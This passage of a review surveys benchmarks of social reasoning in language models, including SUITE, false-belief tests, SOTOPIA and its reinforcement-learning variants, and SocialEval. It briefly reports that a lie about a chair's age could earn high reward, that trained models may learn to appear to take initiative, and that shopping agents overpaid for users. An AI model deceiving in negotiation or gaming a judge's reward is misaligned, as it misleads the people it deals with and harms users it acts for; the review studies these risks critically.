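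Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the full distribution of human answers and comparing a model's answers with it. If 60 per cent of people choose one option and 40 per cent another, a model would do best by giving the options probabilities close to those. This suits questions about what is considerate or embarrassing, but it works less well for a question about where Sally will look, because people who lose track of the story are mistaken. Matching their mistakes helps a model simulate people but not answer correctly.

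Another approach is to ask what one particular person thinks. Zhenze Mo, Chance Jiajie Li and colleagues propose this in their benchmark SUITE, which appears in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), *ToM4AI 2026*. They chose 38 people who comment often on r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that also supplied situations for Social Chemistry 101. Each had written over 6,000 words on average. The model reads a person's earlier comments and a new dilemma, then answers multiple-choice questions about that person's response. There are 227 questions of three kinds:

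- Stance: does this person think the narrator behaved badly?
- Evidence: which fact in the story matters most to them?
- Warrant: which principle, such as fairness or loyalty, connects that fact to their verdict?

Disagreement between people is no longer a problem for the stance questions, because the correct answer is the verdict that this person gave. The answers to the other two kinds of question still depend on how annotators read the comments. Mo and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't always apply the same principles from one dilemma to the next.

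The benchmark includes a control that gives the model a different person's comments. If a model really infers what a person is like from their comments, the wrong comments should lower its score.

| Model | Right person's comments | No comments | Another person's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash | 55.5% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.1% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 53.3% | 40.1% | 53.7% |

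Llama's score rose 13 points when it was given comments, but a stranger's comments helped just as much, perhaps because they showed what verdicts on the forum usually look like. The two Qwen models gained three to four points from having the right person's comments, but that is only seven to ten of the 227 questions. SUITE offers a sensible way to score individual views, but its first results are weak evidence that models can predict them.

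### The transparent popcorn bag

Shortcuts were central to a dispute that began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski published *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Kosinski gave models new versions of two classic false-belief tasks. One was the Sally-Anne type. In the other, someone finds a mislabelled container, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the model completes a sentence about what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 did about as well as a nine-year-old.

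Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one alteration, the bag is transparent, so the person who finds it can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. In another, she can't read the label. These small changes make the usual answer wrong, so a model that has only learned how such stories normally end will fail.

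Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested models more widely in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it. According to Mousavi and colleagues' summary, the models' success was fragile and relied on superficial cues. Scores also tended to be higher on older datasets, which suggests that the models had been trained on those questions. But researchers usually design newer tests to be harder, which could also explain the difference.

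Answer format also affected such results. Shapira and colleagues reported 19 per cent for GPT-3 on a sample of SocialIQA, below the chance level of 33. Mousavi and colleagues reported 56 per cent for GPT-3 on the full development set, after adding instructions on formatting the answer. The two studies' GPT-4 scores differed by only two points. A score far below chance more likely reflects trouble with the format than a consistent misunderstanding of people.

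Kosinski made the test stricter for the paper's 2024 journal version, which has the more cautious title *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A model had to answer eight versions of each story correctly, including versions in which the character knows the truth. GPT-3.5 solved only 20 per cent of the tasks under this rule, which supports Ullman's criticism of that model. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of a six-year-old, which it could not have done by always naming what is on the label.

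### Which criticisms apply to newer models?

Leading models no longer seem to have much trouble with simple changes to a false-belief story. In another paper in Alon and colleagues' volume, Nutchanon Yongsatianchot adapted a task in which a character puts an object in a blue container, one of four, and leaves. Her sister moves the object to another container and then rearranges all four. The model has to give the percentage chance that the character will look first in each container. GPT-5 gave the blue container almost 100 per cent in every condition, whether or not it was told where the object really was and however little reasoning it did. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were less reliable.

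Adults who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 didn't show this bias, which makes it more accurate about the character but possibly worse at predicting what a person would say about her. In the office example, Leo knows about Wednesday, so a model predicting what he thinks Marta believes may need to allow for the bias.

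This task is easier than Ullman's in one important way, because the original container is always correct, whereas his changes made the usual answer wrong. GPT-5 could get a perfect score with a simple rule such as "people look where they left it". The result shows that extra containers and a change of layout don't confuse GPT-5, but it can't show that the model would notice a transparent bag.

Harder changes still lower scores. In the HopToM stories (You et al.), each level of belief depends on a different event, which lowered the scores of models as recent as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Small alterations to simple stories no longer make language models fail, but a high score on stories with a familiar structure still doesn't guarantee a high score when the structure changes.

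The claim that reasoning models depend on exact wording has less support. Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each cleaned SocialIQA question in five ways and found that every model's score varied, including o1-preview's. But people checked only 15 per cent of the rewritten questions. The meaning may have changed in some of the others, in which case a good model's answer should change too.

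SocialIQA still contains shortcuts, but they don't seem to raise current models' scores. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the answer options, and asked them to choose one and guess the question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the models chose correctly but guessed the wrong question. If they also guessed the question, they had probably worked out what it was about, which is closer to answering it properly. By this measure, 23 per cent of SocialIQA items have shortcuts. However, blind guessing among three options is right a third of the time, so luck alone could produce that figure. Models scored 80 per cent both on these items and on the others.

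Contamination, meaning that test questions appear in a model's training data, is harder to rule out. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each question together with its answer. Averaged over the twelve benchmarks, models scored 78 per cent on questions found online and 76 per cent on the rest, and removing the questions found online didn't change the models' ranking. The search's matches were usually right, but it missed many that people found by searching themselves. A web search also can't show whether a developer trained on a downloaded copy of the dataset. New ToMi stories avoid exact memorisation, but their pattern has been public since 2019, and Sclar and colleagues showed that a model can learn it.

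Criticism of answer keys has become more important as models have improved, because a strong model makes few mistakes on the sound questions. Mousavi and colleagues' SocialIQA scores imply that about 41 per cent of GPT-3's errors, and about 72 per cent of o1-preview's, were on questions that the reviewers considered flawed.

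## Role-played conversations with private goals: SOTOPIA

In SOTOPIA's role-plays, which Zhou and colleagues designed, either player can be a language model or a person. A player's score depends on how hard their private goal was, how the other player behaved and what the judge rewards. SOTOPIA has no answer key whose errors could distort the scores.

### An antique chair and two target prices

GPT-4 wrote the 90 scenarios, the 40 characters and the relationships between the characters. The researchers corrected its output and discarded a tenth of the scenarios. Each task combines one scenario with two suitable characters. Each scenario has five such pairs, which gives 450 tasks.

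In one example, someone is selling an antique chair on the patio for $100, and someone else is interested in it. Both players know this, but each sees only their own goal. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90.

Each character has a profile with an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style, a piece of public information and a secret. How much of the profile the other player sees depends on which of five relationships the characters have.

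| Relationship | What each player sees of the other's profile |
|---|---|
| Family, friends or romantic partners | Everything except the secret |
| Acquaintances | Name, occupation, pronouns and public information |
| Strangers | Nothing |

A buyer who is friends with the seller might know that she hates arguments, but a stranger would have to learn this while haggling. The five relationship types don't include colleagues, so Marta and Leo from the office example would have to be acquaintances or friends.

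The players take turns, acting entirely through text. On each turn, a player can say something, make a gesture such as a nod, perform a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, which Zhou and colleagues found was normally enough for people to finish.

In an invented version of the chair sale, the buyer points out a scratch and offers $65. The seller mentions that a restorer worked on the chair last spring and asks for $95. After a few more offers they agree on $85. The buyer wanted to pay at most $80 and the seller wanted at least $90, so each has missed the target by $5, and no other price would have satisfied both. If the judge goes strictly by the targets, even two perfect negotiators can't both get full marks, so tasks like this keep the average goal score below 10 whoever is playing.

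### Seven ratings and their average

GPT-4, the original judge, rated each player on seven dimensions. The table applies them to the buyer of the chair. The last two columns give the 2023 average scores of GPT-4 as a player and of MPT-30b-chat, the weakest of the four models tested.

| Dimension | Range | Question about the buyer | GPT-4 | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How close did the price come to $80? | 7.62 | 4.10 |
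| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer talk naturally and stay in character? | 9.28 | 6.17 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer learn anything new and important? | 3.73 | 2.11 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Do the two get on better or worse than before? | 1.94 | 0.58 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What did the buyer gain or lose? | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer give away a secret or a hidden intention? | −0.14 | −0.07 |
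| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer break a social norm or a law? | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Players can only lose points for secrets and social rules, because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping to both as the minimum.

The overall score is the plain average of the seven ratings. Its limits follow from their ranges:

- Lowest: (0 + 0 + 0 − 5 − 5 − 10 − 10) / 7 = −30/7, or about −4.29
- Highest: (10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 7 = 40/7, or about 5.71

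GPT-4's average was (7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 − 0.14 − 0.07) / 7 = 23.17/7, or about 3.31. This is 76 per cent of the way up the scale, which is ten points wide and extends below zero. A score of zero on every dimension would be 43 per cent of the way up.

Believability and goal completion supply 16.90 of GPT-4's 23.17 points, but believability barely separates GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored 9.15 for believability, only 0.13 below GPT-4, while its total was 2.64 points lower. Goal completion accounts for 1.17 points of that gap and relationship for 0.71. Believability accounts for much more of the gap between GPT-4 and MPT, which often failed to stay in character.

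The scores for secrets and social rules hardly distinguish the four models, which all averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on both. Serious failures still occurred, as in an episode where two prisoners talk shortly before an execution and one has to persuade the other to confess. She begins by revealing that she covered up a crime for her brother. (Her profile describes her as a dedicated police officer, so characters don't always fit their scenarios well.) Such failures barely change the averages. If a model betrayed a critical secret in one conversation out of 100 and scored the minimum of −10 for it, its overall score would fall by only 0.014.

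### Sixty conversations with people

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on 20 hard tasks, known as SOTOPIA-hard. To choose them, they estimated the best result any model could achieve on each task (the average over all models plus three standard deviations) and the worst GPT-4 might achieve (its own average minus three standard deviations), then took the tasks with the largest gap between the two. A task could therefore count as hard because GPT-4's results on it varied widely, even if they weren't especially low.

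The study consisted of 20 conversations between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. The participants didn't know whether their partner was human. These are the ratings from the model judge, with the overall average worked out from them:

| Player | Goal | Believability | Relationship | Knowledge | Secrets | Social rules | Finances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with people | 4.85 | 9.25 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.59 |
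| People, with GPT-4 | 5.95 | 9.15 | 0.60 | 2.95 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.70 | 2.68 |
| People, with people | 6.15 | 9.10 | 0.80 | 2.65 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 2.72 |

People reached their goals significantly better than GPT-4 did, by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the overall averages differ by only about 0.1, so reporting the average alone would make GPT-4 seem nearly as good as people. When human raters scored the players, people talking to GPT-4 still did significantly better than it did (6.53 against 5.25). People talking to each other scored 6.05, but their lead over GPT-4 was not significant in a study this small.

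GPT-4 scored as high as the human players on believability, even though it used 45.5 words per turn to their 16.8. It also kept repeating the other player's point back before answering, a habit known as active listening. The high score is more likely because the judge didn't treat long-windedness as unnatural than because GPT-4 imitated people well.

GPT-4 was also a weak bargainer. In one task, a phone is on sale for $650, the buyer's target is $454 and the seller's is $610. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly $454, so any concession put the price above its target. A human buyer opened at $400 and argued that a phone from a private seller came without a warranty. For the chair, the same mistake would be to open at $80, since a buyer who opens at $65 can raise the offer several times and still pay $80.

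People were also more stubborn than GPT-4. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each pick a few songs, while people held out for their own choice. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 too helpful. The goal score measures how far players get their own way, which is only part of managing people well. Giving way over music can be a good way to treat a friend, but it lowers the goal score with no clear gain in the relationship ratings.

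### Forty episodes with the same person

Each SOTOPIA episode starts afresh, whereas a real buyer and seller might meet again and remember how the other haggled. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put the same two characters through 40 episodes in a row and gave the players a memory of earlier ones. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

When the models had full transcripts of past episodes as memory, every model's goal and believability scores fell as the chain of episodes grew, and GPT-4o's fell most. The models confused their character with the other one, pursued goals from earlier episodes, or opened a conversation by talking about an earlier scenario.

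Part of the fall in believability comes from strict scoring. The GPT-4 judge had overrated late episodes, so Goel and Zhu added a checklist of eight faults and deducted five points for each. Any two faults therefore reduce a believability score to zero. One of the eight faults is continuing to talk after reaching the goal, although real friends often do this. The goal scores also fell, without any such penalties, so the models really were confused.

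Summaries worked much better than transcripts. After each episode, a model wrote a 200- to 300-word summary of what had happened, which bargaining tactics the characters had used and what they had learned about each other. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed close to full marks throughout, while Llama still declined somewhat. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o did best with 300-word summaries and did worse with 1,000 words than with 50.

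Most scenarios could be solved without memory, so near-perfect scores didn't show that the models were using theirs. Goel and Zhu wrote five more by hand, all between friends, that depended on what had happened before. In one, a friend who previously turned down a trip gets another invitation. On these scenarios, the models' average goal scores dropped to between 6.6 and 6.9. GPT-4o scored 5.9 without memory and 6.9 with summaries, so the summaries helped but left it well short of a near-perfect score.

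People maintained their goal scores in the same role-plays. One player, whose character was a designer, needed to borrow $3,000 from a friend. The player remembered that the friend had a backlog of drawings for her design projects, offered to help with them for a share of the earnings, and got $2,000, whereas the friend usually agreed to about $500. Another player got a quiz answer from a friend on the opposing team by bringing up a favour from an earlier quiz, which counts as reaching the goal even though it is cheating.

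Newer models may well handle long transcripts better. The five hand-written scenarios pose a different problem, because the player has to realise without prompting that an old conversation is useful now.

### SOTOPIA as a training ground

A judge that can score any conversation automatically can also provide a training signal, as Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2023. Ruiyi Wang, Haofei Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, put this into practice:

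1. GPT-4 writes 100 new tasks from keywords in Social Chemistry 101, SocialIQA and a third collection of social norms.
2. Ten pairs of characters play each task. GPT-4 plays both sides at first, and later the model in training does.
3. GPT-4 rates how well the players reached their goals, and the researchers keep the highest-rated conversations.
4. The model learns to reproduce what the players said in those conversations.

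This raised the goal score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 5.07 to 7.62 on the full set of scenarios, matching GPT-4. On the hard scenarios, Mistral-7B scored 5.71 and GPT-4 scored 5.89, though human raters saw a wider gap (4.29 against 5.25). The training and test scenarios didn't overlap, but they used the same 40 characters, and GPT-4 had written both sets from similar sources.

A model trained to copy whole conversations also learns their bad lines. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each line. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and rates each line's contribution, a, from 0 to 1. The line's reward is r = G × a, where G is the score for the whole conversation. Suppose the seller of the chair gets a goal score of 8. If mentioning the restorer is rated 1 and the opening greeting is rated 0.25, their rewards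 are 8 and 2.

Yu and colleagues calculated such rewards for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, put them on a common scale and averaged them. Training on all three raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal score on hard tasks to 7.81, with a simpler trained model as its partner. Training for goals alone gave 7.21, and for relationship alone 7.24. Friendliness may help a player get what they want, or a model judge may rate every aspect of a pleasant conversation more highly. We can't tell which from these scores.

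The combined reward leaves out social rules. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can win a negotiation. If the seller added 50 years to the chair's age and got $95 for it, the lie could earn a high reward unless it also damaged the relationship. They report that the trained model remained safe in separate checks, and that its gains persisted with five different partners and five different judges.

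Later work mostly refines when and how to give rewards. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides credit among the lines of a conversation with Shapley values, a game-theory method for splitting a joint gain according to what each contributor adds. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model learns by playing both characters in conversations based on SOTOPIA data. *SocialRL* (Jianing Wang, Xintao Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on whole conversations and changes the reward as they progress. The reward gives more weight to building rapport in early turns, advancing the goal in middle turns, and ending well on both counts in late turns.

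In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), Minzheng Wang, Yongbin Li and colleagues taught models to decide how much to think before each reply. The models choose among four modes, ranging from answering at once to imagining how several strategies would play out. Training favours the mode that brings the highest reward or, if all do equally well, the shortest. A trained model used the most elaborate mode in 53 per cent of the first four turns, then mostly switched to simpler ones as the goals came closer to being met.

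Thinking contributed less than the headline results suggest. Qwen2.5-7B had a goal score of 7.91 on the full set before training. Training it to answer without thinking first raised the score to 8.55, with about 100 tokens per turn. The adaptive version reached 8.95 with about 650 tokens per turn. Thinking helped more on the hard tasks, where the adaptive version scored 7.85 and the version without thinking scored 7.08.

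### Trained specialists and general models

Minzheng Wang and colleagues reported the following goal scores, except those for Sotopia-RL, which Yu and colleagues reported themselves. GPT-4o assigned all the scores.

| Model | All tasks, playing itself | Hard tasks, playing itself | All tasks, with GPT-4o | Hard tasks, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| OpenAI o1 | 7.93 | 5.69 | 8.09 | 6.65 |
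| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.85 | 5.67 | 8.12 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.97 | 5.86 | 7.92 | 6.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 7.91 | 6.21 | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sotopia-RL | – | – | 8.31 | 7.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | 8.95 | 7.85 | 8.60 | 7.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 6.99 | 5.11 | 7.68 | 6.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive | 9.08 | 8.06 | 8.75 | 7.68 |

A model with eight billion parameters scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this table, but the small models had practised the task and the models they were compared with had not. The small models trained on SOTOPIA-style scenarios with rewards from a model judge, and the test used the same format and the same kind of judge. This practice may let a model outscore others that have better social skills.

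The hard-task scores don't show that trained models have overtaken the people who scored 6.15 in 2023, because those people were talking to each other and an earlier judge scored them on 20 tasks. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes a hard set that has since grown to 70 tasks, with five pairs of characters for each of 14 scenarios.

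The same method can score very differently in different papers. Sotopia-RL scored 7.17 on hard tasks in Yu and colleagues' own paper but 3.00 in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026). Jianing Wang and colleagues also tested it on 259 scenarios left out of their own training set. Averaged over four partners, it reached its goal 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.4 for a model trained to imitate good conversations and 42.3 for the untrained model. Its relationship score was lower than the untrained model's (0.26 against 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1), although relationship was one of its training objectives.

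In an example from *SocialRL*, Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without souring the mood. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin himself suggests a one-minute limit and Ethan agrees. The goal score is 0 because the solution wasn't Ethan's. When the trained model plays Ethan, he says "Let's set a quick timer for your next turn", and they settle on ninety seconds. The goal score is 1, even though this limit is less strict and both conversations improved the relationship equally. The example suggests that training on such scores can also teach a model to be seen taking the initiative, whether or not that makes the game faster.

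The best evidence that training teaches something more general comes from tests on different material. Jianing Wang and colleagues also tested their four trained models on AgentSense, whose scenarios come from film and television scripts and can involve more than two characters. The models reached their goals more often after training there too, by 9.6 percentage points on average. Most of the average gain came from the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 46.3 to 68.1 per cent. The strongest, Llama 3.1 8B, rose only from 86.0 to 87.2 per cent. GPT-5.5, without this training, reached 91.7 per cent on AgentSense. It also beat all four models on the SOTOPIA-style scenarios, with 69.0 per cent against 59.6 for the best of them.

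## Branching scripts with fixed choices: SocialEval

For SocialEval, Chen and colleagues had screenwriters fix every reply and outcome in advance. The model only picks the main character's next line, from about two options at a time. Its choices change the story, as they would in a conversation, but a program can score the result. Unlike SOTOPIA, SocialEval therefore needs no simulated partner or model judge.

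### A story as a tree

Each script has a main character with a goal, about five other characters, and an average of 6.5 episodes of dialogue. At the end of an episode the model picks a line, which determines the next episode. A script took about 12 hours and $40 to produce, which is why there are only 153.

In one script, Ming Qin has just started middle school. Three bullies corner him in a toilet cubicle and demand his money, and his goal is to escape the bullying safely. A simplified version of his tree looks like this:

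```
The bullies demand money
├─ He threatens to call a teacher → they beat him and take it
└─ He hands it over and begs → they let him go for now
     ├─ He confides in a teacher → the police stop the bullying
     ├─ He asks his father to move → they move, at a high cost
     └─ He gathers friends for revenge → violence on both sides
```

Chen and colleagues describe such a tree as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a series of choices. It has four parts:

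- The state is the current episode, such as the scene in the cubicle.
- The actions are the lines on offer.
- The transition function gives the next episode for each line. It involves no chance, so the same line in the same episode always has the same result.
- The reward is 1 if the character reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

The transition function reflects the screenwriter's opinion of how people react. Threatening to call a teacher gets Ming Qin beaten up, but in a real school it might scare the bullies off. Moving away would also end the bullying, so someone had to decide whether that counts as escaping safely. A model with a high goal score is good at predicting how these writers' stories turn out, which is related to but different from predicting how real people react.

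### Questions about 32 abilities

SocialEval's other score comes from 2,493 multiple-choice questions about the lines in the scripts. In each, the model picks the line that shows a particular ability, such as leadership, anger management or time management. The 32 abilities come from the Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory (BESSI).

A question on persuasive skill asks what Ming Qin should say to escape the bullies, at least temporarily. The right answer is to hand over the money and beg. In the three wrong answers, he hands it over but says he will tell the teacher, hands it over with a threat, or lectures the bullies about earning money honestly. With four options, random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

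The ability questions are easier than the story choices in one respect, because they name the ability to look for. In the story, the model has to work out whether the moment calls for persuasion or confidence. A wrong line in the story can also rule out success, while a wrong answer to an ability question doesn't affect later questions.

### What random choices would achieve

The average script has 1.41 successful endings among 9.46 plot lines, so a model that picked any plot line with equal probability would succeed about 15 per cent of the time. A model that chose at random at each junction would reach early endings more often than late ones. Only one of the four endings in Ming Qin's simplified tree clearly meets his goal, and such a model would reach it about 17 per cent of the time (1/2 × 1/3), compared with 25 per cent if all four endings were equally likely.

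The true chance level is therefore below 15 per cent if successes tend to come late in the stories. The published figure of 9.46 plot lines may also be slightly wrong. Weighting the averages for each type of script by the number of scripts gives 10.5, which would lower the estimate to about 13 per cent.

### A wide gap on goals and a narrow one on abilities

Chen and colleagues tested 28 models, all from early 2025 or before, and compared them with 20 graduate students.

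| Score | Language | Students, average | Best model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | Chinese | 61.8% | DeepSeek-R1, 47.1% | 14.7 |
| Goals reached | English | 55.2% | DeepSeek-R1, 45.7% | 9.5 |
| Ability questions | Chinese | 80.2% | DeepSeek-R1, 77.6% | 2.6 |
| Ability questions | English | 79.1% | OpenAI o1, 75.5% | 3.6 |

The paper gives the gaps on goals as 23.8 and 17.2 per cent, but these figures are relative to the students' scores.

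The scores don't establish a knowing-acting gap, because small differences add up over a story, as they do over FANToM's sets of questions. If success takes five right choices in a row, someone who gets 91 per cent of choices right will succeed in 62 per cent of stories, and someone who gets 86 per cent right will succeed in 47 per cent. A difference of five points per choice would be enough to produce the whole gap in the Chinese scores.

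The type of story makes a large difference, though. The scripts fall into seven types, according to whose interests the main character serves. These are the Chinese results:

| Type | What the main character does | Scripts | Students | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Seeks a result that benefits everyone | 25 | 60.0% | 58.1% |
| Negotiation | Seeks the best deal available | 29 | 60.0% | 54.1% |
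| Assistance | Helps others | 26 | 70.0% | 54.3% |
| Altruism | Helps others at a personal cost | 26 | 70.0% | 52.4% |
| Competition | Gains at others' expense | 27 | 55.0% | 32.5% |
| Induction | Gets others to accept a loss | 10 | 65.0% | 27.5% |
| Conflict | Acts against everyone's interests | 10 | 37.5% | 32.1% |

The best model almost matched the students on cooperation but was 37.5 points behind on induction. Chen and colleagues classify the first four types as prosocial, which make up 106 of the 153 scripts. If the prosocial, competitive and antisocial groups counted equally, DeepSeek-R1's overall gap in Chinese would grow from 15 points to 19.

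### Kind words that lose the goal

To find out why models failed, Chen and colleagues labelled each available line as positive, neutral or negative in its feelings, thoughts and actions. They then examined the junctions where people and a model chose differently, in scripts with a single successful ending that the people reached and the model did not. At these junctions, the students chose a positive line 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 65 per cent. GPT-4o chose a positive line where the students chose a negative one in 29 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 14 per cent.

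SocialEval concludes that language models prefer positive behaviour even when it means missing the goal. This conclusion fits Llama and GPT-4o much better than it fits the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 chose positive lines 43 per cent of the time, Claude 3 Opus 41 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, almost the same as the students. DeepSeek-R1 still reached far fewer goals than the students did, so being too kind in general can't be the main reason for its failures.

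Where the preference for kind lines does exist, it could reflect a lack of skill or a trained value. Chen and colleagues told the model to choose the line most likely to reach the goal, so a model that chose a kind but useless line may have misjudged which line would work, or it may have put kindness above the instruction. A tester could distinguish these explanations by also asking the model, as an outside observer, which line would succeed. If it named the harsh line but still chose the kind one when playing the role, the choice would reflect a trained value rather than a lack of skill.

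The results by type suggest that values play some part. Developers train assistants not to manipulate people, and induction scripts reward manipulation, so a low score on them may be what a developer wants. But skill matters too. On the antisocial scripts in Chinese, Qwen2.5's score rose from 15.4 per cent with seven billion parameters to 20.2 per cent with 72 billion, and there is no obvious reason why a larger model should have a weaker tendency to avoid harm. Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.0 per cent, about what random choices would get.

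Training experiments also suggest that models lack skill. Jianing Wang and colleagues note that when someone's request for help is refused, insisting may damage the relationship, while giving up at once keeps things friendly but doesn't get the help. Their training raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on SOTOPIA-style scenarios from 52.4 to 59.6 per cent and its relationship score from 0.24 to 0.34. Both scores came from a model judge, but if they are roughly right, the untrained model wasn't simply giving up its goals to preserve the relationship.

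Giving way is harder to defend when someone else pays for it. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as agents that arrange meetings and buy products for a user. They completed nearly all their tasks, but in the purchases most of them gave the seller almost all of the surplus, even when the prompt told them to be wary. The surplus is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The user overpays whether the agents are being generous or bargaining badly, and these results can't show which it was.

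A kind disposition can raise a model's score as well as lower it. *ZenGen* (2026) warns that tests based on outcomes may reward a model for being agreeable when it hasn't understood the situation, and most of SocialEval's scripts are prosocial. The ability questions also partly measure temperament. For *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal features linked to personality traits and then gave it these questions. Strengthening conscientiousness raised its scores for responsibility and teamwork, while strengthening neuroticism lowered its scores for rule-following but raised those for social warmth.

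### Twenty students, ten stories and a translation

The human scores are imprecise because each student played only 14 scripts, two of each type, which gives at most 40 attempts per type in each language. Chance could move a score by about 15 points, so the students' five-point lead on conflict could be due to chance. Their lead on induction is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from only ten stories. The paper also lists a "best human" score of 100 per cent for every type, but a type gets that score if just one of the 20 students got both of its scripts right.

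Both the students and the models reached fewer goals in English, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a difference in social intelligence between languages. Translation errors are a simpler explanation. Professional translators accepted 97 per cent of GPT-4o's translations, but some published examples contain confusing mistakes. A pop star is called Ed in his profile and Aide in the dialogue, and Cinderella's stepsister changes from Aisha to Elsa.

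Many of the situations are also far from everyday life. The scriptwriters modeled their scripts on interactive online videos, and their main characters include a Han dynasty general and a schoolgirl in a zombie outbreak. Another script closely resembles the film *Lady Bird*, so a model's training data may include some of the plot.

Fixed options also leave open whether a model would say any of them unprompted. To check, Chen and colleagues had five models write the next line 100 times in each language. Annotators found that 67 per cent of the Chinese replies and 60 per cent of the English ones resembled one of the options. When a reply did, the model had chosen that option in the multiple-choice test about 80 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that multiple-choice answers reflect what models would say.

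The figures support the weaker conclusion that SocialEval can show which of two scripted options a model prefers, though a model speaking freely would soon depart from both. Multiplying the two percentages shows that a model's own reply matched its choice only about half the time (0.67 × 0.81 = 54 per cent in Chinese and 0.60 × 0.80 = 48 per cent in English). The prompt also pushed the replies towards the options by listing the 32 abilities, telling the model to use one of them, and suggesting a length. Even with this help, if each reply has a 67 per cent chance of resembling an option, a model would stay within the script for five replies in a row only about 14 per cent of the time.

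### Newer models and other ways to fix the outcome

No leading model of 2026 appears to have a published SocialEval score, so the 15-point gap is a result for earlier models. Some fixed-choice social questions are still hard for newer models. The best of 20 models scored 72.1 per cent on SoMBench, a set of 3,481 questions introduced in *ZenGen*. Those questions cover different material, so we can't tell from that score whether the gap on SocialEval's stories has closed.

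*SocialReasonBench* (2026) applies the branching design to video. It asks multiple-choice questions about clips from the game *Detroit: Become Human*, whose 32 chapters branch according to the player's decisions. The answer key relies on the game's records, such as how much one character likes another after a decision. Using an existing game avoids the need to write new stories, but the game's writers, like SocialEval's, still decide how characters react.

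Another approach is to let models talk freely and check the outcome by fixed rules. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) did this with 13 models on 240 tasks each, and also collected SOTOPIA-style ratings of the same conversations. Most of the commercial models were rated highly for reaching the goal, with GPT-4o at 9.12 out of 10 and GPT-6 Astra at 9.75. Success rates under the fixed rules varied much more between models.

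## Language models as judges of social behaviour

A fixed rule can check whether a buyer paid $80 for a chair, but someone has to read the transcript to judge whether the haggling soured a friendship. SOTOPIA's human raters needed up to 15 minutes per conversation, so having two people rate all 450 tasks for one pair of models could take up to 225 hours. Most researchers use a language model as the judge instead.

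### What a judge reads and returns

In SOTOPIA, human raters and GPT-4 each judge the finished conversation using both characters' complete goals and backgrounds. For each character and dimension, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole-number score. To rate the relationship dimension, for example, it describes the characters' relationship before the conversation and what changed, then picks a score from −5 to 5.

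The human raters also saw examples of how to use the scales. A relationship score of −5 was only for two people who would never speak again, and a free pizza was worth one point of material benefit. The GPT-4 instructions that Zhou and colleagues published include no such examples.

A judge can also compare two replies to the same situation. Suppose Marta thinks a report is due Friday, and Leo could tell her either "The report's due Wednesday now, do you want a hand?" or "Everyone else knew about Wednesday." One judge might rate these 8 and 3 and a more lenient one 9 and 6, but both would choose the first. Comparison removes this difference in leniency, but it doesn't show whether the better reply is good unless the judge can also answer "both good" or "both poor". A judge that sees only one reply from each model also can't tell whether a gentle hint would have left Marta still thinking the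 report was due Friday.

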